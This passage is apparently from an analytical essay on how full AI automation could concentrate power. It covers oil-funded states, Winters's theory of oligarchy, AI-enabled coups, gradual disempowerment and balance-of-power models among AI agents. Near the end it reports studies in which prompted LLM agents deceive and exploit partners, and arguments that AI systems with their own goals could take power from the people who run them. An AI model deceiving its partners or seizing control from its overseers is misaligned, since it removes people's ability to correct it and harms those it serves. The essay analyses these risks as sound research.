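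Some dictatorships have shared oil money too. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor in 1970 and later received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share when they fear a revolt, and that most of the Gulf monarchies had reason to fear one.

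Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion, which his forces defeated in the mid-1970s, yet public services kept improving for decades. Either he feared another rebellion, or a welfare state can outlast the threat that prompted it. Drago and Laine doubt that an automated dictatorship would follow his example, because it could detect plots early and defeat an uprising with drones.

### Democracy as a passing phase

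Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, notes that states have existed for about five thousand years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Other social trends have lasted two centuries and then reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece.

Garfinkel also builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's work to explain why industry helped democracy. A poor majority can easily divide up a landlord's fields, but dividing up a car factory would ruin it, and the owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial elites therefore had less to fear from voters than landlords did. Refusing democracy was also riskier for them, because workers lived close together in cities and could stop production.

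Automation could undo both changes. Most people would depend on transfers, and they might demand a lot, since the rich would no longer have earned their money by working. Redistribution would also be simple, because shares in a robot company are easier to divide than a factory. Garfinkel expects this to make the rich more hostile to democracy at the same time as machines make protests easier to suppress.

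Trammell and Patel start from nearly the same facts and reach a more hopeful conclusion, that redistribution should get easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies. If machines did both, voters could tax far more without losing that effort. Most people also think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. Both arguments could be right. If redistribution becomes easier, voters will want more of it, and owners will have more to gain by stopping them. The outcome would depend on which side had more power during the transition.

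Garfinkel's historical argument gives little reason to expect the owners to rule. Most of the five thousand years of dictatorship it draws on took place in farming societies where few people could read. An automated country would also have a small group of owners, but its citizens could read, communicate instantly and remember governing themselves.

### Losing influence without losing the vote

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought whose views Qureshi summarises, expects that elections, courts and the right to strike might all formally survive in a country where a small group with powerful AI can now largely ignore them.

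Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose power even if nobody intended it. Companies now have to please customers and keep workers, governments have to collect taxes from people and recruit officials, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. AI could weaken all these constraints at once. If companies replaced their workers with AI, households would have less to spend, and companies would cater to them less. Governments could get their revenue from AI companies and leave more decisions to AI systems. People might get most of their news, entertainment and even friendship from AI.

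A society might resist a change in one area by relying on the others. Voters could regulate companies that gained too much influence, but those companies could pay for most of the government's budget and run the systems that voters rely on to understand the news. The government might also worry that regulating them would make the country fall behind others. In this account the rich can lose influence too, because owners who made decisions themselves would lose money to owners who left them to AI.

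The argument is strongest where competitors that fall behind suffer quickly, as companies and armies do. It is weaker where people can tolerate inefficiency. If its citizens still wanted human judges, a rich country could keep them even if AI judges were faster.

Cheap persuasion might change what the public wants. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. The elite may prefer a closely divided public, because a small push can then change which side has the majority. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite divides the public faster. Rival elites can reverse this, since each may want to unite people behind its own position so that the other can't win them over later. That requires more than one group able to pay for persuasion, which is less likely if ownership is highly concentrated.

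### Support for people who don't work

Rich countries already support millions of people whose labour they don't need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point to the disabled, the destitute and especially the elderly, who receive large transfers in nearly every developed country. The survival of pensions suggests that political power doesn't depend entirely on labour being needed.

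This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the premise, but it doesn't show that everyone could live this way. Most pensioners used to work, and the workers who pay for them expect to be old one day and may have parents who would need their help if pensions stopped. Owners who will never need a transfer would have none of these reasons to support one. Rich countries also do much less for poor people abroad, who can't vote in their elections. That suggests votes and fellow feeling matter a good deal, and full automation would not necessarily remove either.

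Trammell and Ho also explain how the rich could keep one another paying taxes. If one rich person cheats on taxes today, the others pay for the courts that punish the cheat, because they would be punished too if they stopped. No individual gains by refusing, even if all of them would be richer without the tax. In principle, this arrangement could continue after workers had lost their bargaining power.

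Trammell and Ho don't think people should rely on owners to enforce taxes on one another, because the rich might agree among themselves to stop, or some shock might change what they expect of one another. Concentrated ownership would make such an agreement easier. Five people who own nearly everything could agree to abolish a tax much more easily than five million taxpayers who each own a small part of the capital and can't all meet. This kind of enforcement is therefore weakest when ownership is concentrated, which is also when everyone else would depend on it most.

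### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel argue that real power may come from being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction", and that many people could keep the power to cause damage even when they have nothing useful to withhold. AI might even give more people this power, for example by helping them engineer viruses. Trammell and Patel compare political power to physical fitness, which people used to get from their work. Most people now have to exercise on purpose, and a country could similarly create new ways for citizens to exert pressure.

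The power to destroy is a poor substitute for a strike, though. Workers can stop for a day, return when they get a better offer, and stop again if the employer breaks its word. A strike also needs many people to agree, so it gives a large group more power than a small one. Someone threatening to release a virus can't release it gradually, and might kill the people whose interests they claim to represent. One fanatic could make the same threat as a million reasonable citizens. Governments would have good reason to respond with more surveillance, which would also make ordinary protest harder.

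Trammell and Patel want a safer form of this power, enough to give people a say in laws without crippling the world. Trammell and Ho mention legal switches that would let citizens turn off some of the machines, much as workers now withdraw their labour. In the island example, a switch would help the poor even if they could not win a revolt, because the rich would lose output whenever they broke a promise. But the poor would have to get the switches while they still had enough influence to demand them, and then stop the owners from disconnecting the switches.

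### How much institutions can do alone

Constitutions and courts might also restrain owners who have no other reason to share power. The essay *Extreme power concentration* treats political power as largely the product of economic, military and ideological power, though it also calls politics a classic means of redistribution. Krier (2026), who works on AI strategy at Google DeepMind, gives rules more importance. He argues that using AI to improve democracy, the rule of law and the separation of powers will be some of the most useful work of the coming years.

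Krier argues that inefficiency has served as a hidden safeguard. Today, a minister who wants to persecute an opponent needs help from many officials, and some of them will stall, leak or resign. If AI carries out every order immediately, the law has to provide the protection that reluctant officials used to. Rules would matter more, but officials would do less to uphold them. Krier, Justin Bullock and Samuel Hammond have warned of a "Despotic Leviathan", a state that AI has made powerful enough to dominate its society.

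Norway is the best evidence for his side, since its institutions kept control of oil wealth that could have corrupted them, but institutions elsewhere have often failed. Von Knebel cites research showing that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become autocratic avoid collapse. Those governments still needed workers and soldiers, so a need for labour has not been enough to protect democracy. The premise may exaggerate what people would lose under automation, but the same evidence makes it harder to trust institutions to hold up without that support.

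### Cases that could separate the views

In the Gulf monarchies, foreign workers do most of the private-sector work, but they can't vote and receive few public benefits. Citizens do much less of that work and receive far more benefits. Being needed as a group therefore doesn't guarantee political power, at least when employers can send individual workers home and recruit others. Citizenship and the ruler's fear of unrest seem to matter more. If Gulf governments cut citizens' benefits as surveillance improved, while oil revenue stayed high, that would suggest that fear of unrest had been sustaining those benefits.

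New oil democracies such as Guyana provide another test. Guyana already held competitive elections when it began producing oil in 2019, but its institutions were weaker than Norway's. Krier's view will look stronger if Guyana stays democratic as oil pays for more of the government's budget, and Drago and Laine's will look stronger if its rulers use the money to avoid answering to voters.

The most direct evidence would come from democracies where AI companies start to pay a large share of taxes. Pensions and unemployment benefits would be more informative than spending on job training, which might fall simply because there were fewer jobs to train for. If pensions and benefits kept pace with national income as workers lost bargaining power, government transfers would look likely to last. If they fell behind while elections remained free and most voters still wanted them, that would be an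 early sign that votes were losing their influence.

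## What rule by a small elite would be and how it could last

An oligarchy might be hard to recognise, because a small group could rule a country that still held elections. People also use the word loosely, for anything from a few rich donors to a dictatorship. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters gave it a narrower meaning in his book *Oligarchy* (2011). *Billionaires Oligarchy within*, a review of the book in La Vie des idées, describes Winters's oligarchs as people who command enough wealth to defend their fortune or social position with it, and oligarchy as the politics of that defence.

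### What counts as an oligarchy

In *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011), Winters describes the United States as both an oligarchy and a democracy. Rich Americans disagree about abortion and immigration as much as everyone else, so ordinary democratic politics settles those questions. But nearly all of the rich want to keep their money, and they have something close to a veto over policies that threaten it.

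The review objects that this definition seems to make every country with rich people an oligarchy. A stricter definition is more useful here. In an oligarchy, a small group holds decisive power and can defend its wealth and position against everyone else. If most citizens could probably tax away half of the group's property by voting and campaigning for it over several elections, the country is not an oligarchy, however rich the group is.

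High inequality alone therefore isn't rule by a small elite, because voters might be able to reduce it whenever they chose. A market with few sellers isn't enough either. Three airlines may overcharge their passengers, but a parliament can still break them up. Ordinary lobbying doesn't qualify either. It wins favours that most people don't notice, such as a subsidy for dairy farmers, but often fails once enough voters object.

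One-person rule differs from oligarchy. Winters told FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025) that a dictator belongs to an elite, a broader category than oligarchs that also includes elected leaders, drug lords and figures such as Gandhi. Elites get their power in many ways, while oligarchs get it from wealth. One person can be both, as when a billionaire wins an election or a president gets rich in office. If a dictator can ruin any rich supporter at will, those supporters don't hold decisive power.

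An elite can be generous and still rule. On the imaginary island where one household owns every machine, suppose the household gives everyone else plenty of food, though no law requires it to. The others live well, but they can't make the household keep giving, so it still rules them. If a few households shared the machines and the power, this would be an oligarchy. *Winters on Oligarchy* (2011) notes that the rich defend their wealth even in countries with strong welfare states, such as Finland.

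If a state owned all the AI, whether a small elite ruled would depend on who controlled the state. According to In These Times' *Oligarchy in the U.S.A*, oligarchs in Winters's sense don't have to own the wealth they command, so ten officials who ran the state's AI for their own benefit could count as oligarchs. If voters could inspect what those officials did and replace them, the state would be a democracy.

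The people who controlled a dozen AI firms could also form an oligarchy, even if the firms kept one another in check. Winters counts only people as oligarchs, not organisations. In his account of the Roman Republic, the political system mainly stopped any one oligarch from ruling alone, while protecting the wealth that all of them drew from land and slaves. Checks within a ruling group don't necessarily help anyone outside it. The firms could compete fiercely for customers and still act together to stop a tax that most voters wanted.

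### Turning money into political influence

The most familiar route to oligarchy is buying influence. By Winters's estimate, the richest Americans had about 10,000 times the average income of the bottom 90 per cent, roughly the ratio between Roman senators and slaves and farmers. He doesn't claim that they had 10,000 times the political power, and a billion dollars may not buy a thousand times as much influence as a million. But one rich person can pay for lawyers and lobbyists year after year, while thousands of ordinary citizens would have to organise and stay organised to match that influence.

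His best example is the American income tax. From 1913 the tax fell only on roughly the richest 1 per cent, and the top rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. The rich responded by filing only 19 per cent as many returns in 1921 as in 1916, while people who were merely well off filed more than before. Congress then cut taxes for the very rich in 1921, 1924 and 1926. Lower incomes in the 1921 recession may explain some of the fall in filings, but the contrast with the merely well off suggests that the ability to resist the tax mattered a good deal.

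AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on politics. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose about sevenfold between 2023 and 2024, to nearly $1.8 million. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action.

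These sums are large for a single issue, but $100 million is less than 1 per cent of what candidates and outside groups spent on the 2024 federal elections. The donors also disagree with one another. On Winters's account that is normal, because the rich unite only when someone threatens their wealth. A better test would be whether these donors united in opposition if a legislature seriously considered taking a large share of AI profits.

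Rich donors don't always face rich opponents. The review in La Vie des idées points out that billionaires in Switzerland, Austria and Georgia went into politics without a billionaire rival. Money may also buy more influence where inequality is already high. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that if AI had arrived in the America of the 1950s, progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy would probably have contained the damage.

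### Controlling the strongest models

A few people could also gain power by controlling AI systems that nobody else had. With those systems, they might understand markets, laws and opponents' plans better than any legislature, and they could decide who else got to use the systems.

Part of the necessary gap already exists because Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Axios reported in November 2026 that many of their employees no longer thought the strongest ones were safe to release, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

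The stated reason for holding these models back is safety, and nothing in these reports suggests a plan to rule anyone. But a model that is too dangerous to sell is still available to whoever runs the company. This gap in access between the company and the public matters more the longer it lasts and the more the company can do with the model in private.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a much more extreme version of this, presented as unlikely. In it, governments that fear falling behind their rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use that advantage to buy up much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and then become partners of the security services. They could pressure a whole country by cutting off its access to AI, much as workers can now with a national strike.

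The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the government might have more power than AI companies within a ruling elite. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

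In August, though, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The case is good evidence that a state can punish an AI company that tries to limit how officials use its product, but weak evidence that officials can do whatever they like, since judges ruled against them once and the government didn't take the company's property. The case also shows that the second route could end with officials in charge instead of shareholders.

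### Seizing power with machines

Anyone who seizes power by force has needed many people to cooperate. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 soldiers and officials, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is less than one in 20,000. If machines did most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, that chance would be 82 per cent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could allow a small group to take power by replacing the people whose cooperation it would once have needed. The group might be company executives, military commanders or a head of government who already holds office legally. It wouldn't need to own much beforehand, so it could take power even if labour's share of income didn't fall and fortunes didn't grow.

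In the past, new weapons have changed who could rule. Carvalho mentions the samurai, whose lifelong training with the sword was little use against conscripted peasants with modern rifles. But rulers still needed peasants to fire the rifles, and the people who carried them could later make demands.

AI could also help defend against a coup, for example by spotting unusual orders early. The outcome depends on whether the same few people control both the forces that might carry out a coup and those that might stop it. A coup could produce a dictator instead of an oligarchy, particularly if one person controlled the machines.

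### What owners might do with power

Owners who ruled might still want everyone else to have money to spend. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which people buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries. For each good, one oligarch owns a cheap method of mass production that needs a staff of skilled workers however much it sells. The method is profitable only if enough people buy the good, and many buyers of goods beyond the necessities are skilled workers.

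AI lets each oligarch replace skilled staff with software. Each gains by doing this, but when all of them do it, the skilled middle class disappears. Oligarchs who make necessities keep their customers and save on wages, but those who make luxuries may have only a handful of other oligarchs left to sell to.

The oligarchs then have two ways to save the mass market. They can tax their own profits to pay a universal basic income (UBI), or they can block AI and keep the skilled workers employed. For example, suppose everyone earns $100 from unskilled work, and each good sells for $1 and costs its oligarch 50 cents to make. The formulas in the model then give these results, per person:

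| Tax on profits | UBI | Goods each person can buy | Total profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100 | $50 |
| One third | $20 | 120 | $40 |
| Two thirds | $50 | 150 | $25 |

The oligarch who makes the 150th good wants a tax of two thirds, because at any lower rate nobody can afford that good, while the one who makes the 80th good wants no tax. If the maker of the 150th good sets policy alone, people get a UBI of $50. If the state can't collect a tax that high, that oligarch would rather block AI, provided skilled workers could then afford the 150th good on their wages.

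The result changes when oligarchs compete to pay a politician for the policy they want. Each dollar of UBI brings back only 50 cents in additional profit, so a UBI lowers their total profit, and those who oppose it can outbid those who want it. AI then goes ahead and the UBI falls to zero. The oligarchs block AI only if they expect a high tax afterwards. An earlier presentation, *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2024), adds that owners may also pay to block AI and preserve the middle class if they value keeping their companies alive for its own sake.

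In this model, oligarchs have all the political power from the start, so it can't be used to predict whether AI would give them that power. It does show that a group of oligarchs may treat people worse than a single oligarch with the right interests would, and that the group's members may disagree about taxes.

In the model, people can also still sell unskilled work. Under full automation the $100 would disappear. The commercial reason for a UBI would be weakest then, when people needed one most, because an owner who wanted a yacht could have machines build it without first selling soap to millions of people.

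### What has ended oligarchies

Lock-in means that a distribution of wealth or power has become so durable that ordinary shocks no longer change it. If a regime has the same probability $p$ of falling every year, it has an even chance of lasting about

$$T \approx \frac{0.69}{p}$$

years. Suppose war, a disputed succession, a split among the rulers and a revolt by people whose work they need each have a 1 per cent chance of ending it in any year. It then has an even chance of lasting 17 years. If automation removes two of the four dangers, that rises to 34 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, all the dangers together must come to less than 0.07 per cent a year. Lock-in therefore requires automation to weaken nearly every threat, because a single one that survives at its old strength is enough to prevent it.

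Full automation would, almost by definition, end the rulers' need for human labour. Succession would probably become less dangerous if AI systems followed a founder's instructions after the founder's death, or if better medicine postponed that death. But a ruler who lives longer also blocks the ambitions of others near the top for longer, which could make a split within the elite more likely.

Wars and economic crises have weakened the rich even where they didn't remove them. In 1955, after the crash of 1929, the New Deal and a world war, the real incomes of the richest 0.1 per cent of Americans were 20 per cent lower than in 1915–20, while working-class incomes had doubled since about 1920. Winters's own figures show that this weakness lasted for decades, since the incomes of the richest didn't take off again until the 1970s. Yet he told FORO that oligarchs are strongest in ordinary times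 and that their weakness after a crisis doesn't last long.

Automation may do little to prevent crises of this kind. A country with robot soldiers can still lose a war to one with better robots. War would stop threatening a ruling group only if the group controlled the whole world or had reached a very stable peace with its rivals. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could make the world more stable. That is possible, but it would require one of these conditions, and no government has yet achieved either.

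The fall of a ruler doesn't always end an oligarchy. Winters found that after Suharto lost power in Indonesia and Marcos in the Philippines, both countries gained a free press and real elections, but rich families captured the elections.

### Whether the rulers would fall out

Small ruling groups split easily. The Roman Republic limited what any one oligarch could do with an army, and it broke down when men like Julius Caesar gained personal command of large parts of the legions. AI could make this problem worse, since a machine that obeys one person completely may be more dependable than any legion. Each member of a ruling group would have reason to worry about who controlled the machines.

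This is a strong objection to the idea that one particular group would rule forever, but it gives the public less reason for hope. When Rome's oligarchs lost their collective rule to emperors, ordinary Romans did not get a democracy. In nineteenth-century Britain, by contrast, rival politicians needed to win over voters and feared crowds. Rivals in an automated country might find the public useful only if it still controlled something, such as votes that counted or a share of the machines.

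A split could help more if it happened early, before either side had automated its army and police. Saint-Paul's luxury producers, for example, would have a selfish reason to side with workers who wanted a UBI, and might offer them lasting political rights in return for support.

### Whether owners would keep control

Owners might also lose out to the state or to their own machines. Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, pictures a pyramid with AI-run industry at the bottom, the state at the top and a thin layer of shareholders in between. The machines do the work and the state enforces the law, while the shareholders contribute nothing that either needs. Their wealth consists of legal claims that the state can cancel.

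Borretti argues that once AI runs everything, the state no longer has to respect owners' claims to their shares to keep people building companies. In a major war, the state could arrest the owners and transfer their shares without stopping the factories.

Winters's history suggests that the rich would resist, since oligarchs have armed themselves or hired militias when states failed to protect property. Borretti replies that a state won't let companies have autonomous weapons, just as it doesn't let them have nuclear ones. The dispute with the Pentagon fits Borretti's view that officials have more power than owners. But owners who act early might put their own people in charge of the state before it has reason to act against them, and in either case a small group would control the machines.

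Borretti argues that the officials then lose control as well. People are the slowest part of any military decision, so a state that lets AI decide can beat one that waits for its generals. Eventually the leaders only choose from options that AI systems have written, and those systems can predict what the leaders will choose. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who take power with AI could lose it to AI with goals of its own, because they have to trust the systems that carry out the coup and can't easily use other people to keep those systems in check.

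Like the argument for gradual disempowerment, this one depends heavily on competition. A group with no serious rivals can keep people in charge even if that makes it slower. But such a group also faces no danger of war, so its rule could last much longer. Much the same conditions would therefore protect human rulers from losing power to their machines or to anyone else.

Borretti also doubts that a vastly more intelligent system would serve people forever, even if its makers had trained it to. This claim is about the goals such systems would have, and it could be wrong even if the argument about competition is right.

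### The phrase "permanent underclass"

People who worry about these outcomes often say that anyone without capital will join a "permanent underclass". The term is misleading. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* explains that in the 1980s "underclass" meant people who lived on welfare although they could work, and that writers associated them with crime and drug abuse. Under full automation, people would be out of work because no employer needed them, whatever their habits.

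The division between rulers and ruled may also fall between countries. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that if the usual premises are true, countries without frontier AI of their own could lose most of their economic and political leverage. A rich family in such a country might have little say over the systems its wealth depended on.

Krier, who puts more faith in institutions, expects people to remain the beneficiaries of the economy even if AI runs it without their help, because the machines would still make what people ask for. If that is right, it is a good reason to doubt that humanity as a whole would become an underclass, but the machines might still serve only the people who could pay.

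## What would let many agents coexist without one dominating

No small group can rule if enough independent people and organisations hold their own wealth and power. A pluralistic equilibrium is a stable arrangement of this kind, in which many agents pursue their own goals, none can dominate the rest, and none gains by trying.

### Who counts as an agent

An agent here is anything with its own goals and control over resources it can use to pursue them. People, firms and states all qualify. An AI system would qualify if it held property or made its own decisions. A million copies of a model that all obey one company count as a single agent, because they act as one.

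A network of agents might also be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* describes a paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who expect developers to build and connect many cheap, specialised agents because the best models are too expensive for most tasks. If these agents began to act together, outsiders would face one strong agent instead of thousands of weak ones.

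Whether an agent gains by trying to dominate depends partly on what it already has. Suppose a leader holds 40 of the world's 100 units of wealth, and a war for control would destroy 20. The winner would get the remaining 80 and the loser nothing. On average, the leader gains only if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent, while a rival with 15 units gains if its chance is above about 19 per cent. Agents need better odds if they value each extra unit less than the one before. If satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, the leader needs a chance of about 71 per cent to break even.

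*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests that abundance would favour peace, because a larger share of enormous wealth wouldn't be worth the risk of fighting for it. In this example, though, making everyone ten times richer leaves the odds unchanged, since the prize and the possible loss grow together. Abundance helps only if agents become so rich that more wealth is nearly useless to them. It doesn't help with agents who mainly want to rank above everyone else, as the essay acknowledges.

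An automated world could settle into several arrangements. Under a single dominant power, one agent can overrule all the others combined, so everything depends on its goals, and nobody can correct it if they turn out to be bad. In an oligopoly, a handful of AI systems, or the companies or states that run them, watch one another and form alliances. Its members could check one another, as Rome's oligarchs did, without helping anyone else. In a fully dispersed world, billions of agents trade and compete, and none is large enough to affect the others much, but competition might leave them with only what they need to survive.

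### Polyarchy and the right to leave

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word "polyarchy" for real democracies, which fall short of the ideal but let nearly all adults take part in politics and openly oppose the government. In his 1971 book *Polyarchy*, he argued that governments are more likely to tolerate opponents when suppressing them would do the government more harm than tolerating them. Such tolerance is a kind of pluralistic equilibrium within one state. The two effects of automation that worried Garfinkel, easier repression and larger demands for redistribution, could each upset it.

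Plurality among states doesn't guarantee polyarchy inside them. Ten dictatorships with equally good robot armies could prevent one another from dominating while denying their citizens the vote. A country could also remain a polyarchy while a foreign power made most of the decisions that affected it.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a framework in which people could found communities with very different rules and move between them whenever they liked. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) considers how advanced AI might break this framework. If borders are open and communities are bad at preserving their way of life, one culture could replace all the others, perhaps with the help of personalised propaganda. If communities shut out foreign people and ideas, the world could stay stable and diverse, but members may be unable to leave,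 including people born into cruel communities.

Somebody also has to enforce the right to leave. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that the enforcer must be able to overrule every community, so people can't escape the enforcer. In an automated economy, people might also live on payments from their own community and lose them if they leave. They could then leave only if they owned something they could take with them or another community would support them.

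### A leader and four rivals

Agents with roughly equal power can combine against whichever of them becomes too strong. Suppose one agent has 40 per cent of the world's economic and military strength, and four others have 15 per cent each. The leader can beat any one of them, but together they have 60 per cent and can beat the leader. As long as the four would fight together, the leader has little reason to attack.

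If the leader then grows by 30 per cent a year and the others by 20 per cent, its strength after $t$ years, relative to all four rivals together, is

$$\frac{40}{60}\left(\frac{1.30}{1.20}\right)^t$$

This reaches 1 after just over five years, when the leader has half of the total. The alliance loses its advantage much sooner if some members stay out.

| Years | Leader's strength relative to four rivals | Relative to three | Relative to one |
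|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 3.98 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 5.94 |

Without one of the rivals, the other three can hold the leader back for only about a year and a half. If the leader persuades one rival to change sides, the two have 55 per cent of the total from the start. Each rival may also hope that the others will do the fighting, since it benefits if the leader is stopped, whether or not it helped.

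A rival that joins the leader could itself be left behind later. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that no bloc form at all. But a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop it from splitting.

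Many scholars of international relations have believed that when one state threatens to dominate, the other leading states will combine to stop it. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) notes that almost all the evidence for this comes from modern Europe and the twentieth century. The book examines eight older or non-European cases, including the Assyrian empire, ancient India and China's Warring States, and concludes that much of the conventional wisdom doesn't fit them. Rome came to rule the whole Mediterranean, and one of the Warring States conquered all the others. The four rivals in the example have the strength to stop the leader, but these cases suggest that they may not organise in time.

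### Whether a lead keeps growing

The leader in the example pulls ahead because it grows faster. One possible reason is increasing returns, where being larger helps an economy grow. This effect could be strong if AI lets a country turn its output directly into more workers.

For example, suppose an economy's yearly growth rate, in per cent, is half its size. A leader of size 40 starts out growing at 20 per cent, and each of its four rivals, of size 15, at 7.5 per cent. If the rivals don't trade with one another, the leader has half of the total in a little over two years. If they trade so freely that they grow like a single economy of 60, they start at 30 per cent and the leader falls behind. Forethought similarly concludes that only a leader with more than half of world output can outgrow a trading bloc of everyone else. The United States has about a quarter of world output, but together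 with its allies it already has more than half.

A single company would find this harder. Forethought considers an AI company with a temporary monopoly and $1 trillion of physical capital, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. To overtake them in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Forethought originally estimated that doubling would take about a year at first, but it now thinks faster growth is more plausible.

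Rivals can also copy the leader. Forethought regards this as the best reason to doubt that one country would outgrow the rest. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are abroad. An AI system might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make.

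A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets will leak more slowly once AI systems do all the research, because no human employees will know them and no human spies can get in. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly AI improves. If rivals follow the same path $L$ months behind the leader, and ability doubles every $D$ months, the leader is $2^{L/D}$ times as capable as its rivals. A three-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every six months, but 8 times if it doubles every month. Training a new model still takes months, and each improvement has tended to need much more computing than the last. Both make a runaway lead less likely, though they would matter less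 if AI systems could learn to improve themselves without retraining.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated competition between a leader and a follower under thousands of combinations of assumptions. The follower tended to catch up in only about 20 per cent of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment could respond.

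These percentages aren't forecasts, because Sytsma's simulation drew each assumption evenly from a wide range. In more than half of the range for AI progress, a lead in AI is self-reinforcing, and runs in that part of the range produced 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps. The model also has only two blocs, so it can't show what a coalition of followers would do.

Its results on timing are more useful. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer before trying to restrict its chips and supply chains. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 per cent of the runs with it. If AI can rapidly improve itself, rivals may have to act while the leader's advantage still looks modest.

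### Trade between agents that can do everything

Agents that gain from trading with each other have a reason to keep the peace. People want many different things, so they can usually find a trade that benefits both sides. Two AI systems that each wanted to use as much of the world as possible for a single purpose would have much less to offer each other.

Full automation could also make it easier to do without trade. No country can currently make advanced chips alone, so even a leader would suffer if it cut itself off. Forethought supposes that a sudden break in trade might reduce every country's output to a third. Recovery would take nearly 48 years if output doubled every 30 years, as it roughly has in recent history, but only 19 months if it doubled every year. A leader in a fast-growing world might therefore accept a loss that no government would risk today.

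### Punishment, reputation and promises

Cooperation is hard to sustain unless agents punish those who cheat. Researchers often study this with a game in which players put tokens into a common pot that benefits everyone equally. Each player does best by contributing nothing while the others contribute. When people can spend some of their own tokens to punish one another, they contribute about 12 more tokens in the final round.

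AI agents don't seem to respond in the same way. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the final contributions of language-model agents fell slightly when punishment was an option, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens depending on model size. The agents tended to punish generous players more and showed almost no sign of retaliation. Developers could probably train or instruct agents to punish cheats, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that AI agents will enforce cooperation unless designed to.

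Punishment also requires agents to remember who cheated. Suppose two agents earn 3 each whenever both cooperate. If one cheats, it earns 5 that time, but the other never trusts it again and both earn 1 from then on. If $\delta$ is the chance after each deal that they will meet again, cooperation pays when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

This is true when the chance is at least 50 per cent. AI could help, since AI agents don't age and can keep detailed records of how others have behaved. But an agent with a bad reputation might start again as a copy with a new name, so others would need a way to trace the copy to its owner. Reputation also does little to deter an attempt at complete domination, because an agent that succeeds won't need anyone's trust.

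Communication helps agents coordinate, but also deceive. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, a November 2026 study, used prompts to make some AI agents honest and others deceptive. The honest agents used messages to announce their intentions, and they forgave accidental failures to cooperate. The deceptive ones used messages to make excuses while they kept exploiting their partners. When agents played in pairs and could stop cooperating with a partner, the deceivers died out. In a game with a common pot, the deceivers prospered because the others couldn't exclude them from the benefits.

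An alliance against a leader has the same weakness as the common pot, because a member that promises troops and then keeps them at home is still safer if the alliance wins. The alliance is more likely to hold if the other members can withhold benefits such as trade or shared technology from one that doesn't help.

AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's code before making an agreement, which would make it harder to plan a betrayal in secret. This would help agents that wanted to keep the peace, but it would also help a group that wanted to combine against everyone else.

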